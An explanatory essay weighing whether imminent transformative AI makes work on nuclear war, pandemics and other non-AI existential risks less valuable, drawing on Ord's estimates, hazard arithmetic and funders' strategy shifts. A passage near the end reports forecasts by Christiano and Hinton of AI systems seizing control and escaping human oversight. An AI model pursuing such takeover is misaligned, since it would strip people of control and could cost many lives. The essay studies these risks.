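# Whether Imminent Transformative AI Makes Work on Other Existential Risks Less Valuable

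## The question and the ideas it rests on

Nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and rare natural disasters such as asteroid impacts could each kill a large part of humanity, and a small community of researchers, officials and donors works to prevent them. Many people in that community now also expect artificial intelligence to transform the world, some of them within a few years. They disagree about whether this is a reason to work less on the other dangers.

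Suppose a specialist in nuclear arms control believes that AI will probably transform the world in about five years. She is planning a crisis hotline between two nuclear powers. Finding the right officials will take two years and negotiating the arrangement another three, and most of the benefit will come from crises averted in the decades after that. If AI upends international politics in year five, those decades may never come, or the hotline may be irrelevant when they do. She could leave the field for AI policy. She could stay, because a nuclear war in the meantime would be as terrible as ever and might wreck humanity's chances of handling AI well. She could use her contacts and expertise to work on the use of AI in nuclear command. Or she could answer that she took the job to protect people who are alive now, not because of theories about the far future. The foundation that pays her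 salary has the same options, with more money at stake.

### Transformative AI and existential risk

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, an overview by the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, uses this comparison throughout. Ploughs let people grow more food per head, so some could live in cities and specialise in metalwork or writing. Steam engines multiplied what a worker could make. But progress was still limited by how fast people could come up with ideas and apply them. AI that replaced human labour in research and business would remove that limit, and its owners could run as many copies as their hardware allowed. A change on that scale might then take decades or less, instead of the centuries or millennia the earlier revolutions took.

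Transformative AI is defined by its effects, while artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by ability. 80,000 Hours uses "AGI" for systems that can compete with people at almost all cognitive tasks. A company could own such a system for some time before farms, armies and hospitals worked any differently. The AI transition is the whole period in which developers build transformative AI, it spreads, and most of its long-run effects become settled.

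A person's AI timelines are a probability distribution over when transformative AI arrives. Someone might put 20 percent on the next three years, 40 percent on the seven after that, and the rest on later dates or never. Timelines are "short" if most of the probability lies within about ten years, so this person's timelines, with 60 percent in that period, barely count as short. Forecasts vary widely. Near the short end, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

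An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of another permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow. A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity or badly damages civilization worldwide, whether or not the damage is permanent. A nuclear war that killed two billion people and left the rest to rebuild over a century or two would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. How much that difference matters depends partly on whether one accepts longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are a main consideration in what we should do now. Longtermists consider extinction far worse than the two billion deaths because it also prevents all later generations from existing. People who care mainly about those alive now see a much smaller gap.

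"Other risks", from here on, are existential and global catastrophic risks whose main source is not AI itself.

### State risks and transition risks

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted dangers by how they depend on time. A state risk comes from being in a certain condition and adds up for as long as that condition lasts. A transition risk, which Bostrom called a step risk, comes from moving into a new condition.

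Asteroids are the standard example of a state risk. *State vs. step risk*, an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, a site for effective altruists (people who try to work out where money and labour do the most good), gives a simple version. If nobody can deflect it, an asteroid of a given size is more likely to have struck by 2030 than by 2029, because there is one more year in which it could strike. The probability of a catastrophe in a single year is its annual hazard. When that hazard is small and steady, doubling the number of years roughly doubles the risk. The risk from nuclear arsenals also builds up over time, though less regularly, because each year brings different false alarms and border crises, and some chance that one of them escalates.

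The arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task, is a transition risk. The danger depends on how the transition happens, including whether the builders can control what they have built, whether rivals are racing them, and whether governments are ready. Waiting does not add risk in the same way. Bostrom compared a transition to crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast does not halve the danger. Going slowly does not remove the danger either. According to the EA Forum entry, whether to postpone or prolong a transition depends on the particular risk. Extra years before superintelligence help if people use them to prepare.

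Timelines matter to the arms-control specialist because an early AI transition may shorten the time that humanity is exposed to state risks. If transformative AI arrives in 2031 and ends the danger from asteroids and nuclear arsenals, then work on those dangers can prevent only the catastrophes that would have struck before 2031, rather than those of a whole century. The danger could end because AI brings the means to deflect asteroids, stop outbreaks within days and make disarmament safe, or because the transition goes so badly that nobody is left to protect. If AI arrives but the danger remains, for example because the missiles stay in their silos, then the years after 2031 count too, and the period of exposure is shortened much less.

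Some hazards also change over time. Biotechnology is getting cheaper, new techniques soon reach people with modest training, and language models may speed that up. The risk of an engineered pandemic could therefore be higher over the next five years than over the last five, and even a short period of exposure could be dangerous.

### Ord's estimates

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord made the best-known attempt to quantify all these dangers. He gave his best guess at the probability that each would cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years, usually rounded to the nearest factor of ten. In the table, "unaligned AI" means AI whose goals conflict with human goals.

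| Source of risk | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years (2020) | Direction of Ord's revision (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | Mixed |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | Mixed |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Up |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Down, then perhaps mixed |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | None given |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | None given |

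Ord finished the text containing these numbers before Covid-19 and well before ChatGPT. Looking back in early 2024, Ord gave no new figures and thought none had changed very much, but did say which way the four largest had moved.

Nuclear risk had risen. Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals was two years from expiry, and the MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45 percent of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, had withdrawn. Climate risk had fallen because the worst cases had become less likely. Emissions were well below the most pessimistic of the standard scenarios, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had narrowed its estimate of the likely warming if carbon dioxide doubles, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. A reader then pointed out that the IPCC also expected more harm at any given temperature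 than before, and Ord conceded that "mixed" might be the better word for climate as well. On pandemics, Covid had exposed weak institutions and divided publics, but scientists had produced several vaccines within a year. On AI, Ord weighed a worsening race between companies against a sudden rise in government attention.

These figures are one careful person's judgement, and other estimates differ widely. One critic's estimate of the yearly chance of extinction through nuclear war is about 800,000 times smaller than the one Ord's figure implies. The one in a thousand in the nuclear row is Ord's estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war, not of nuclear war itself. Ord kept it low because there was no known scientific pathway from an all-out war with existing arsenals to human extinction.

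Even so, the gap between the first row and the third matters here, because Ord rated the existential risk from AI a hundred times higher than that from nuclear war without assuming that transformative AI was a few years away. Anyone who accepts those figures already has some reason to favour work on AI, whatever their timelines, so an argument from imminent AI has to provide a further reason.

### AI in late 2026

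METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks progress by the length of task a model can complete. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines METR's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which an AI agent should succeed half the time. In March 2025 the horizon was about an hour. METR's latest update, from November 2026, is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the update found that recent models can finish tasks with checkable answers that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The doubling time is better established than the horizons themselves. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check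 of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times, the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, but a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Some tenfold increases are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Most of the tasks are software tasks, and models do worse on work that calls for judgement. Faisal also reports that METR asked models to design evaluations for its own research and found none of the designs good enough to use, although the best model came close, whereas a year earlier every model had fallen clearly short.

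### Comparing causes at the margin

Knowing which danger is largest does not tell a foundation where to send its next million dollars. For that, effective altruists commonly compare problems on three factors. Scale is how much good it would do to solve a given share of the problem. Tractability is how large a share a given percentage increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness is how large a percentage increase one more dollar represents, which is greater when few people are spending anything. Put in these units, the three multiply together:

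good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The percentages cancel, leaving marginal value, which is the good done by one more unit of money or labour, given what people are already spending. Marginal value can differ greatly from average value. For example, a field may have done excellent work with its first hundred million dollars but have little use for another hundred million.

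Some invented numbers show how this can go. Say that eliminating nuclear risk would be worth 1,000 units of good, or 10 for each percent, and that the field spends $50 million a year. Eliminating AI risk would be worth 5,000 units, or 50 for each percent, and that field spends $1 billion. In both, raising resources by 1 percent solves a tenth of a percent of the problem. An extra $1 million is a 2 percent increase for the nuclear field, so it does 10 × 0.1 × 2 = 2 units of good. For the AI field it is a 0.1 percent increase, and does 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5. The nuclear grant wins by four to one, although the AI problem is five times as large. (In reality AI work may be neglected too. 80,000 Hours estimates that only a few thousand people focus on its most important challenges, far fewer than work on climate change.)

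Suppose the foundation now decides that transformative AI is close. It might conclude that nuclear work has far fewer years of danger left to prevent, and cut its estimate of the nuclear problem's scale to a fifth. The nuclear grant then does 0.4 units of good, slightly less than the AI grant. AI has undercut the nuclear project by lowering the project's own value. Short timelines can also do this by reducing tractability, since a hotline that takes five years to negotiate prevents nothing if the world changes in four. Or the foundation might leave its view of nuclear work unchanged and conclude that AI work has become five times as valuable because so little time remains. The nuclear grant still does 2 units of good, but the AI grant now does 2.5 and outweighs it.

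A foundation that can move its money freely makes the same choice whether AI work outweighs other work or AI undercuts the value of that work. The arms-control specialist may choose differently in the two cases. If AI work merely outweighs hers, and she would be no good at AI work, she has as much reason to carry on as before, because her hotline is still worth as much. If AI undercuts the hotline's value, she has reason to look for other work, even if she never works on AI.

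## The case for shrinking work on other risks

People who think imminent transformative AI is a reason to do less about nuclear war, pandemics and climate change have four arguments. Three are reasons to think the other work is less valuable: it has fewer years in which to do good, AI will settle the problems it deals with, or its plans will go out of date. The fourth is that the other work is as valuable as ever but AI work is worth more.

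### Fewer years of exposure

The first argument is mostly arithmetic. An effective altruist who had told a research fellow that short timelines make nuclear work less important backed up the claim with a short calculation. If *h* is the annual hazard of nuclear conflict, the chance of getting through one year without a conflict is 1 − *h*, and the chance of getting through *T* years in a row is that number multiplied by itself *T* times. So the chance of at least one conflict is

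P = 1 − (1 − h)^T

If the risk of nuclear conflict is 0.5 percent a year and transformative AI is 50 years away, the risk of a conflict before AI arrives is 1 − 0.995^50, or 22 percent. If AI is 15 years away, the risk is 1 − 0.995^15, or 7 percent. These timelines assume no nuclear war occurs first, since a war could delay AI. Bringing AI forward by 35 years therefore removes about two-thirds of the danger that arms-control work could have prevented. If AI is five years away, the risk is only 2.5 percent. The same reasoning applies to asteroids, engineered pandemics and anything else that could strike in any year.

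Projects that take time to set up lose even more. The arms-control specialist's hotline needs five years of preparation, so it would have 45 useful years if the AI transition is 50 years away, only ten if it is 15 years away, and none if it is five years away.

The formula assumes that the years are independent, which is not quite true. A quiet decade suggests that the hazard was lower than people feared, and one crisis can lead to another. For a hazard this small, though, these links may not change the result much. If the true hazard is equally likely to be 1 percent a year or zero, the risk is 20 percent over 50 years and 7 percent over 15, close to the original figures. The result would change more if the hazard were highest in the next few years, because an early AI transition would then cut off only the safer years.

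The argument depends much more on its other assumption, that AI's arrival is a real break after which the old danger no longer counts. Suppose AI arrives in 15 years, but there is an even chance that the nuclear danger then continues as before. The risk over 50 years is then about 15 percent, halfway between the 7 percent if the danger ends and the 22 percent if it continues, so early AI removes only a third of the risk instead of two-thirds. One reader who otherwise agreed with the calculation thought a break of roughly this kind was at least 50 percent likely, but would not put the chance of a nearly complete break as high as 99 percent.

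### Solved, moot or out of date

One argument for shrinking work on other risks is that superintelligence will settle them whether it goes well or badly. If its goals are aligned with human ones, it could probably solve these problems better than the people now working on them. If it is misaligned and kills everyone, the other risks will no longer matter. In 2022, an advocate of AI work who was urging fellow longtermists to consider changing careers wrote that AI will probably be either extremely good or extremely bad and that "it's difficult to be AI-neutral".

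For longtermists, both the good and the bad outcomes add to the stakes. The same advocate argued that an aligned superintelligence would speed up the growth of whatever people value, such as wealth or knowledge, and that a small early increase in a growth rate makes an enormous difference later. Small differences in how fast Covid spread, for example, had large effects on how many people caught it.

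How much this reduces the value of other work depends on the probability of the outcomes in between. If someone gives 45 percent to a transition that solves the other problems, 45 percent to one that kills everyone, and 10 percent to the outcomes in between, a project whose benefits all come after the transition keeps only a tenth of its value. If they gave the outcomes in between 60 percent, it would keep 60 percent of its value. Benefits that arrive before the transition are unaffected.

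Another reason to stop is that AI may change prices, governments and public opinion so much that today's plans no longer fit. This reason applies even if AI turns out neither very well nor very badly. A study of how to build clinics in a poor country could be very useful if AI takes 20 years to transform that country's economy, but useless if the change comes next year. The hotline could also be outdated by the time it opens, because the two governments may be running their crisis communications through AI systems, or the dangerous rivalry may be between two other countries.

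This argument supports waiting more than AI work. A foundation convinced by it alone would save its money, keep its options open and make new plans when the situation was clearer. It might even hesitate to fund AI projects, since rapid change could make those obsolete too. A milder response is to choose projects that produce results sooner. In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), 80,000 Hours suggested that people working on any cause consider aiming for earlier results or changing their plans to allow for transformative AI. Some funders apparently already want this. Critics of the shift to AI describe pressure on projects to achieve a lot within a couple of years or else to aim at a world with AGI. At an effective altruism conference in the San Francisco Bay Area, they often heard people express doubts about their own non-AI work. The critics acknowledge that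 this evidence is anecdotal.

### The bottleneck argument

The same critics set out what they take to be the common structure of these claims:

1. How good the future will be depends on how the AI revolution goes, which makes that revolution a bottleneck, and work in other areas has no significant effect of its own.
2. If so, the only effective thing to do is to help the AI revolution go well.
3. The only effective way to do that is to work directly on AI, for example on safety and alignment.

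It follows that direct work on AI is the only effective work. Few people would defend a conclusion that strong, and critics dispute every step, but rejecting one premise does not defeat the whole argument. Someone might accept the first two premises and reject the third, perhaps because a nuclear war would ruin any chance of a careful AI transition. Preventing nuclear war would then be worth doing, but its value for the long-term future would come entirely from its effect on AI. 80,000 Hours applies a similar test to its own projects, asking how much the work helps make AI go better, which it distinguishes from how closely the work is related to AI. Research on engineered pandemics can pass that test. So could the hotline, if it kept two governments talking while they raced to build superintelligence, but a plan whose benefits begin in 2050 would be much less likely to pass.

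### Undercut or outweighed

The bottleneck argument is that imminent transformative AI makes work on other risks less valuable. A foundation could reject all three of the argument's premises and still give everything to AI work, if it thought that work was more valuable than work on other risks.

The critics' published objections to the undercutting argument deliberately left this possibility aside. Some commenters replied that this omitted the main point. One argued that if AI work is almost always worth more, it hardly matters whether other work has kept its value. Another worried that people who concluded AI had not made their work useless would carry on without asking whether they could do much more good elsewhere.

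Ord's estimates suggest when the commenters are right. The undercutting argument matters most where the comparison with AI is already close. Ord put the existential risk from AI at a hundred times that from nuclear war. If a given sum of money removed the same fraction of either risk, it would do a hundred times as much good spent on AI. Cutting the time we are exposed to nuclear war by two-thirds would raise the ratio to three hundred, which would change nobody's decision. For engineered pandemics, however, the ratio is only about three. Pandemic work could be the better use of money if it were somewhat more neglected or more tractable, and the same two-thirds cut could make AI work the better use again.

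The critics replied that they doubted AI work outweighs everything else in general. Some large projects, perhaps in climate change or animal welfare, might do a great deal of good in areas where AI will have little influence. AI could also make some work more valuable. For example, controls on the ingredients for biological weapons do only moderate good while an attacker's main obstacle is knowing how to use them, but the controls would matter more if AI supplied that knowledge. The commenter who had argued that AI work outweighs other work agreed that AI makes some projects less valuable, but expected that taking AI into account would rarely make an already promising project look much better.

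Another commenter suggested, as a compromise, that AI lowers the value of other work by 50 to 90 percent without making it useless. Even that discount could redirect a lot of money. The critics accepted that a project can lose much of its value if AI might solve the problem it addresses, but they would not apply the same discount to every project, because AI raises the stakes for some.

Short timelines also strengthen the outweighing argument. If transformative AI were 40 years away, a foundation could spend a decade on nuclear risk and turn to AI later, but if it is close, the chance to influence it may soon be gone. 80,000 Hours gives this as one of its reasons for concentrating on AI now, before laws and norms are in place.

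### Who holds the view, and how firmly

The 2022 advocate took one of the strongest positions, arguing with more than 75 percent confidence that longtermists who want to do the most good should work on AI or on things that improve its development. In the discussion that followed, the advocate put the share who should do so at 95 percent. The advocate thought that even most longtermists with a background in biology should switch. This work could be research, but also politics, communications, earning money to donate, assisting researchers or writing realistic fiction about AGI. The advocate accepted that people might stay in other fields for personal reasons.

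Much of the case rested on a low estimate of the value of work on other risks. The advocate thought Ord's figure for engineered pandemics was far too high, because a disease that killed 99 percent of people would leave about 80 million alive, and perhaps a thousand could be enough for the species to recover. A forecaster who objected put the risk of extinction from biological causes by 2045 at substantially more than 1 in 10,000, but could not give details because of the rules of a forecasting tournament. The advocate also rejected spreading effort across several causes as a hedge, arguing that AI work would still be far more valuable even after the best opportunities had been taken.

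80,000 Hours has a more moderate view. It has ranked AI among its top problems since 2016, and its January 2026 list, which Small Wars Journal (2026) reprinted, began with power-seeking AI systems and extreme concentration of power. But the list also included other risks, with engineered pandemics third, great power conflict fifth and climate change ninth, though nuclear war had no entry of its own. 80,000 Hours says that not everyone should work on its top problems, partly because a person could have 100 times the impact in a job that suits them better, and partly because returns fall as more people join a field. It also says that AI and biological risks would plausibly remain its top issues even if it cared only about people alive today, provided that AGI was transformative and could arrive as soon as 2030.

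A problem can rank low on that list for reasons other than short timelines. In *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* (2024), 80,000 Hours moved climate change out of its group of most pressing problems. Its later guide, *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, explains that climate change will do enormous damage but is unlikely to end civilisation, and that it already receives far more money than work on engineered pandemics. Someone who expected no transformative AI this century could accept both points.

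In November 2026 Paul Christiano opened a series of lectures in Toronto by warning of a high risk that AI will take over within three years. Christiano helped invent the technique of training AI on human ratings, heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and run the world, and that one person would have as little chance of stopping them as of defeating the US military. Many people would probably die during the takeover or soon after. Christiano thinks the chance of takeover in those three years is "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as fast as possible, and hopes that governments will slow development down.

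Christiano puts the risk of an AI takeover in the coming year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). An interview from the same month gives a 1 in 3 chance that, without any slowdown, AI companies could within a year have superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). This higher figure is the chance of having that power, not of using it. At the Toronto lectures, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, agreed that superintelligence is closer than expected and that nobody knows how to keep it under control (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*).

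Compared with the nuclear calculation, these figures make a strong case for the size of AI risk. A nuclear hazard of 0.5 percent a year comes to 1.5 percent over three years, and most nuclear conflicts would not be existential catastrophes. A 50 percent chance is more than thirty times as large. But Christiano was giving a forecast, not advice on how to divide a budget, and his figures don't measure how much an extra million dollars would reduce the risk of takeover. If governments did slow AI down, as Christiano hopes, the world would also spend more years exposed to nuclear war before any transition, which would restore some of the value of nuclear work.

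Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for stopping the development of superintelligence in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), and they think a child born in the United States today is more likely to die from AI than to finish high school. Yet on the book's website, in *Isn’t the danger from smarter-than-human AI a distraction from other issues?*, they write that nuclear war and bioterrorism are also real threats and that other issues should not be ignored. They consider AI uniquely pressing because of the money behind it. Investors are not spending tens of billions of dollars on creating superviruses, and private companies are not competing to build ever larger nuclear weapons. AI also keeps making its builders richer until it crosses some dangerous threshold, and nobody knows where that threshold is.

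Their answer may be milder partly because of their audience. They want governments and the public to act on AI, and a country can deal with several threats at once, especially if it is spending very little on one of them. A foundation with a fixed budget, however, can spend more on AI only by spending less on something else.

### Organisations that have moved

80,000 Hours is the clearest example of an organisation that changed course because it expects AGI soon. In April 2025 it announced that it would focus its proactive effort on helping people work on the transition to AGI. It kept its older articles online and continued to list other jobs, though with a higher bar. It planned to do little or no new research on careers unrelated to AI. It said that AGI could plausibly arrive within a decade, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier, and that it had too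 few researchers to cover both AI and everything else well.

That is mainly an outweighing argument. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that its decision would leave nuclear and pandemic work more neglected, and it did not say that this work had become useless. It described the change as "taking a bet" and suggested that someone else might start a careers service for nuclear security or for the parts of biosecurity that do not involve AI. Its announcement referred to AGI by 2030 until January 2026, but it has since become less confident about early dates. It now considers AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, and gives each period a probability below half, but it has kept the strategy.

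The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a think tank, made a more complete switch. It began at Harvard in 2019 as the Legal Priorities Project, which looked for the most valuable subjects for legal research and studied several, including pandemic preparedness and the design of institutions. According to LawAI's *Practical legal analysis for AI policy*, the founders became convinced that AI was the highest-priority legal challenge of their time and saw a lack of rigorous research on it, so they decided to work only on AI. This too is an argument from importance and neglect, and it does not include a date for AGI.

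The closure of the Long-Term Future Fund, which could support work on any risk to the long-term future, is weak evidence of the same shift. The fund announced in August 2026 that it was closing, and EA Funds, the organisation that housed it, opened a fund for AI alone. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (Lundin, 2026) says the new fund has a new full-time team. But the closing announcement, *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, is mostly about the managers' other commitments and the legal difficulty of unusual grants, and the old fund had already been giving mainly to AI projects for several years. The change still affects donors, because a donor who wants to support nuclear work through EA Funds no longer has an obvious place to send the money. The EA Forum's entry on the *Transformative AI Fund* lists only three others, for animal welfare, global health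 and development, and effective altruism's own infrastructure.

Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, also closed a public fund in 2026 that had supported work on AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons. Its *Emerging Challenges Fund* page explains that running the fund took sustained attention and that Longview is better at advising major donors. Its *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* remains open, though, and a consortium to reduce nuclear dangers that Longview helped to start invited a second round of proposals in May 2026. A fellowship programme in Cambridge that chose to prioritise AI cited the AI researchers nearby and the success of its former AI fellows, and added that other risks were no less important.

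Timelines can also affect how a funder divides money within AI. Coefficient Giving is a large funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. One of its priorities in *Navigating Transformative AI* is new projects that would be especially valuable if transformative AI arrives soon. A funder can support such projects without taking money from nuclear or pandemic work.

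## The case for keeping work on other risks

The Worldview Investigation Team at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares ways of doing good, set out the bottleneck argument in order to reject it. The team published its objections in July 2025. Hayley Clatterbuck posted them and answered readers' comments.

The team largely accepts that world-changing AI is coming. It disputes only that this makes other work useless, or nearly so. Some people come close to that view. Albert (2025), in *AI can solve all EA problems, so why keep focusing on them?*, asked why anyone who expects superintelligence would spend time and money on problems it will probably solve if it shares human values, but also listed some possible reasons.

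### Whether everything depends on AI

The bottleneck argument rests on the premise that other work significantly affects the future only through AI. In the extreme form of this premise, the AI transition is a single event that leads to either utopia or extinction. The critics think the transition may instead be many separate changes that reach different places at different times.

Supporters of continued work on other risks cite a failed prediction about nuclear weapons. In 1951 the philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote that, unless something quite unforeseeable happened, the century would end in one of three ways: the end of human life, a return to barbarism after a catastrophic loss of population, or a single world government with a monopoly on the major weapons. None of these happened. Even in warfare and diplomacy, which nuclear weapons changed most, earlier progress in conventional arms,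 statecraft and international agreements still mattered.

One failed prediction is weak evidence, and unlike nuclear weapons, advanced AI might be able to negotiate treaties and draft laws. *The future will be weirder than that*, an essay addressed to animal advocates, argues that only two futures are plausible: either AI progress slows down, or superintelligence makes the world radically strange. It criticises advocates who expect AI to invent cheap cultured meat but leave today's regulations and farm lobbies in place. Someone planning a hotline between two present-day governments could be making the same mistake. But the essay accepts that AGI may not come soon, and it grants some merit to the argument that AI is too unpredictable to plan around, which favours work that looks good in the near term.

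To refute the claim that work on other risks is useless, critics need only show some chance that it will keep an independent effect after the transition to transformative AI. If that chance is small, though, the work still loses most of the value it would otherwise have had from then on.

### A 10 percent chance of disaster

Critics of the argument from extinction reply that work on other risks keeps most of its value unless the chance of extinction from AI is very high. If there is a 10 percent chance that misaligned AI causes human extinction, there is a 90 percent chance that it does not, and in those futures the other work will still have been worth doing. The other work therefore keeps about 90 percent of its value.

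The loss is smaller still for a project that does some of its good early. If half the benefits come before the transition, a 10 percent chance of disaster removes only 5 percent of the project's expected value. Suppose instead that all the benefits come afterwards and that an AI takeover would wipe them out. If the chance of takeover is 50 percent, which is close to Christiano's figure, the project keeps half its expected value. For it to lose nine-tenths this way, the chance of disaster would have to be 90 percent.

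This calculation leaves out the chance that AI goes well and solves the problem itself. Someone who gives a 10 percent chance to AI killing everyone and a 50 percent chance to a transition that ends the nuclear danger should expect a treaty's later benefits to matter in only 40 percent of futures, not 90 percent. The critics reply separately that many problems have political and cultural obstacles that intelligence alone may not remove.

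The critics also point out that AI is not the only danger that could make other work pointless. A worldwide nuclear war would ruin most other projects too, but people do not usually conclude that everyone should drop their other work to prevent one. Using Ord's estimates, the critics argue that the two risks differ only in degree. On those figures, the chance of an existential catastrophe reduces the value of later benefits by 10 percent for AI and by 0.1 percent for nuclear war.

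A hundredfold difference in degree can still determine where money should go. Suppose an AI project cut the chance of disaster from 10 percent to 9. Every other project with benefits after the transition would then keep 91 percent of its value instead of 90. The gain to each is small, but it applies to nearly everything people will do from then on. Someone can therefore accept the 90 percent argument and still put AI first. The critics also mention other reasons for favouring AI work, including that AI is still being developed, so working on it now is like working on nuclear weapons in 1943.

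### Uncertainty about every plan

Some argue that AI will make present plans obsolete, so it is better to save money and wait. Critics reply that more information nearly always helps, so there is always some case for waiting, which AI strengthens but did not create. They add that some knowledge, such as that of human psychology and moral philosophy, will stay useful whatever happens.

Uncertainty does not necessarily lower a plan's expected value. If AI is equally likely to help or hinder a project by the same amount, the two possibilities cancel out. The philosopher Hilary Greaves calls this "simple cluelessness". For example, if AI were equally likely to double the hotline's value or reduce it to nothing, the expected value would not change.

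But that balance may be rare. A detailed plan depends on particular officials, machines and rivalries, and a large change seems more likely to disrupt some of these than to make the plan work better. If AI had a three in four chance of making the hotline worthless and a one in four chance of doubling its value, the hotline's expected value would fall by half.

The critics' symmetry argument is harder to answer. If AI makes the future too unpredictable for plans about nuclear war or pandemics, it does the same for many plans about AI. AI systems, companies and laws will change, and some current AI safety work will turn out to be irrelevant. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Should Suffering-Reducers Focus on AI?* describes similar doubts. People disagree about when advanced AI will arrive, how fast it will then improve and how hard it will be to align. Proposals to regulate AI or pause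 its development could have unintended effects, and even progress on alignment might make AI easier to misuse.

Very short timelines also limit what AI work can achieve. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* describes a scenario in which AI arrives early and people working on AI safety are fairly rich from their investments in AI companies, but probably cannot spend most of that money effectively before AI research is automated. An AI safety institute that needed five years to hire its staff would be too late in that scenario, just as the hotline would.

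The symmetry is incomplete because much AI work is meant to take effect before or during the transition. Someone who tests a model for dangerous behaviour this month does not need to know what the world will look like in 2035. The hotline's planner does, since most of its benefits come after it opens. But some work on other risks is also near-term, such as helping a hospital prepare for next winter's outbreaks, and some AI work depends on the distant future, such as drafting a constitution for a world of superintelligent machines. The symmetry argument therefore counts against plans that depend on a distant and changed world, whichever danger they address.

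The critics also warn that a field that pauses will lose expertise and resources, and might have nobody left to help when AI changes the problem. An arms-control specialist who changes careers loses touch with her contacts and no longer trains the next generation. The critics don't estimate how quickly this happens or how much it would cost to rebuild a field. A funder persuaded by their warning might keep a small group of experts employed while postponing expensive projects, which would preserve much of the knowledge without committing to today's plans.

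### Whether AI work wins by default

Work on other risks can lose much of its value because of AI and still do more good than the AI work that would replace it. Suppose AI reduces the value of a pandemic grant from 10 units of good to 2. If the best available AI grant of the same size does only 1 unit, the pandemic grant is still the better choice.

Work on AI can also do harm. The critics note that people worried about existential risk from AI helped to found and fund companies that sped up AI development. If today's safety work also brings transformative AI closer, and that AI is likely to be dangerous, the work could be worse than doing nothing. In the discussion of *Cause prio cruxes in 2026?* (Clatterbuck, Moss and colleagues, 2025), one reader contrasted the many "sure bets" in global development with work on AI, which the reader said has a high chance of achieving nothing or doing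 harm.

This contrast supports the case for global development more than the case for arms control. A charity can count the children it has vaccinated, but nobody can identify a nuclear war that a hotline prevented. Most attempts to prevent rare catastrophes, including those involving AI, will probably make no visible difference. Disliking that kind of gamble therefore gives a donor a reason to avoid work on both nuclear war and AI, but hardly a reason to fund the first and reject the second.

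The last step of the bottleneck argument is that only direct work on AI can make the transition go well. The critics reply that progress on one problem often helps with another. For example, biosecurity work produces systems for detecting outbreaks and arrangements for countries to cooperate, and the expertise behind them could help in an AI crisis that needed a worldwide response. More speculatively, they suggest that progress on climate change could ease tensions between countries that need to cooperate on AI.

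Strong advocates of AI work need not accept that last step, and *Longtermists should work on AI* (2022) does not. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* argues that a good transition needs much work that neither AI safety nor biosecurity naturally covers. But if "AI work" includes everything that might help, the claim that only AI work matters becomes much weaker, since an arms-control group, for example, could accept it without changing what it does.

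The critics don't say how large these indirect benefits are. They acknowledge that someone would need to establish how each benefit comes about, and they do not claim that biosecurity or climate work is the best way to improve the transition. Their examples show that work outside AI can help, which is enough to refute the claim that only AI work can. A foundation choosing between a disease-detection network and an AI safety laboratory would still need to know how much each would help.

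### Less valuable, or less valuable than AI work

The commenter who suggested that AI lowers the value of other work by 50 to 90 percent objected that the critics had attacked only the extreme version of the claim. The exact figure within that range can change which grant is the better choice. In the earlier invented example, the nuclear grant did 2 units of good and the AI grant did 0.5, so the nuclear grant would still do more good if it lost less than 75 percent of its value. After a 50 percent loss, it would do twice as much good as the AI grant, but after a 90 percent loss it would do less than half as much.

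Some funders outside AI already argue for a moderate version of the claim. *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are*, written by a grantmaker who funds alternatives to animal protein, puts at least a 50 percent chance on AGI or transformative AI arriving within one to six years. It argues that effective altruist grantmakers who work on problems other than global catastrophic risks should do more to prepare. If AI's arrival would end a project's usefulness, that 50 percent chance alone would halve the expected value of any benefits due after six years. A project that paid off within a year would lose much less.

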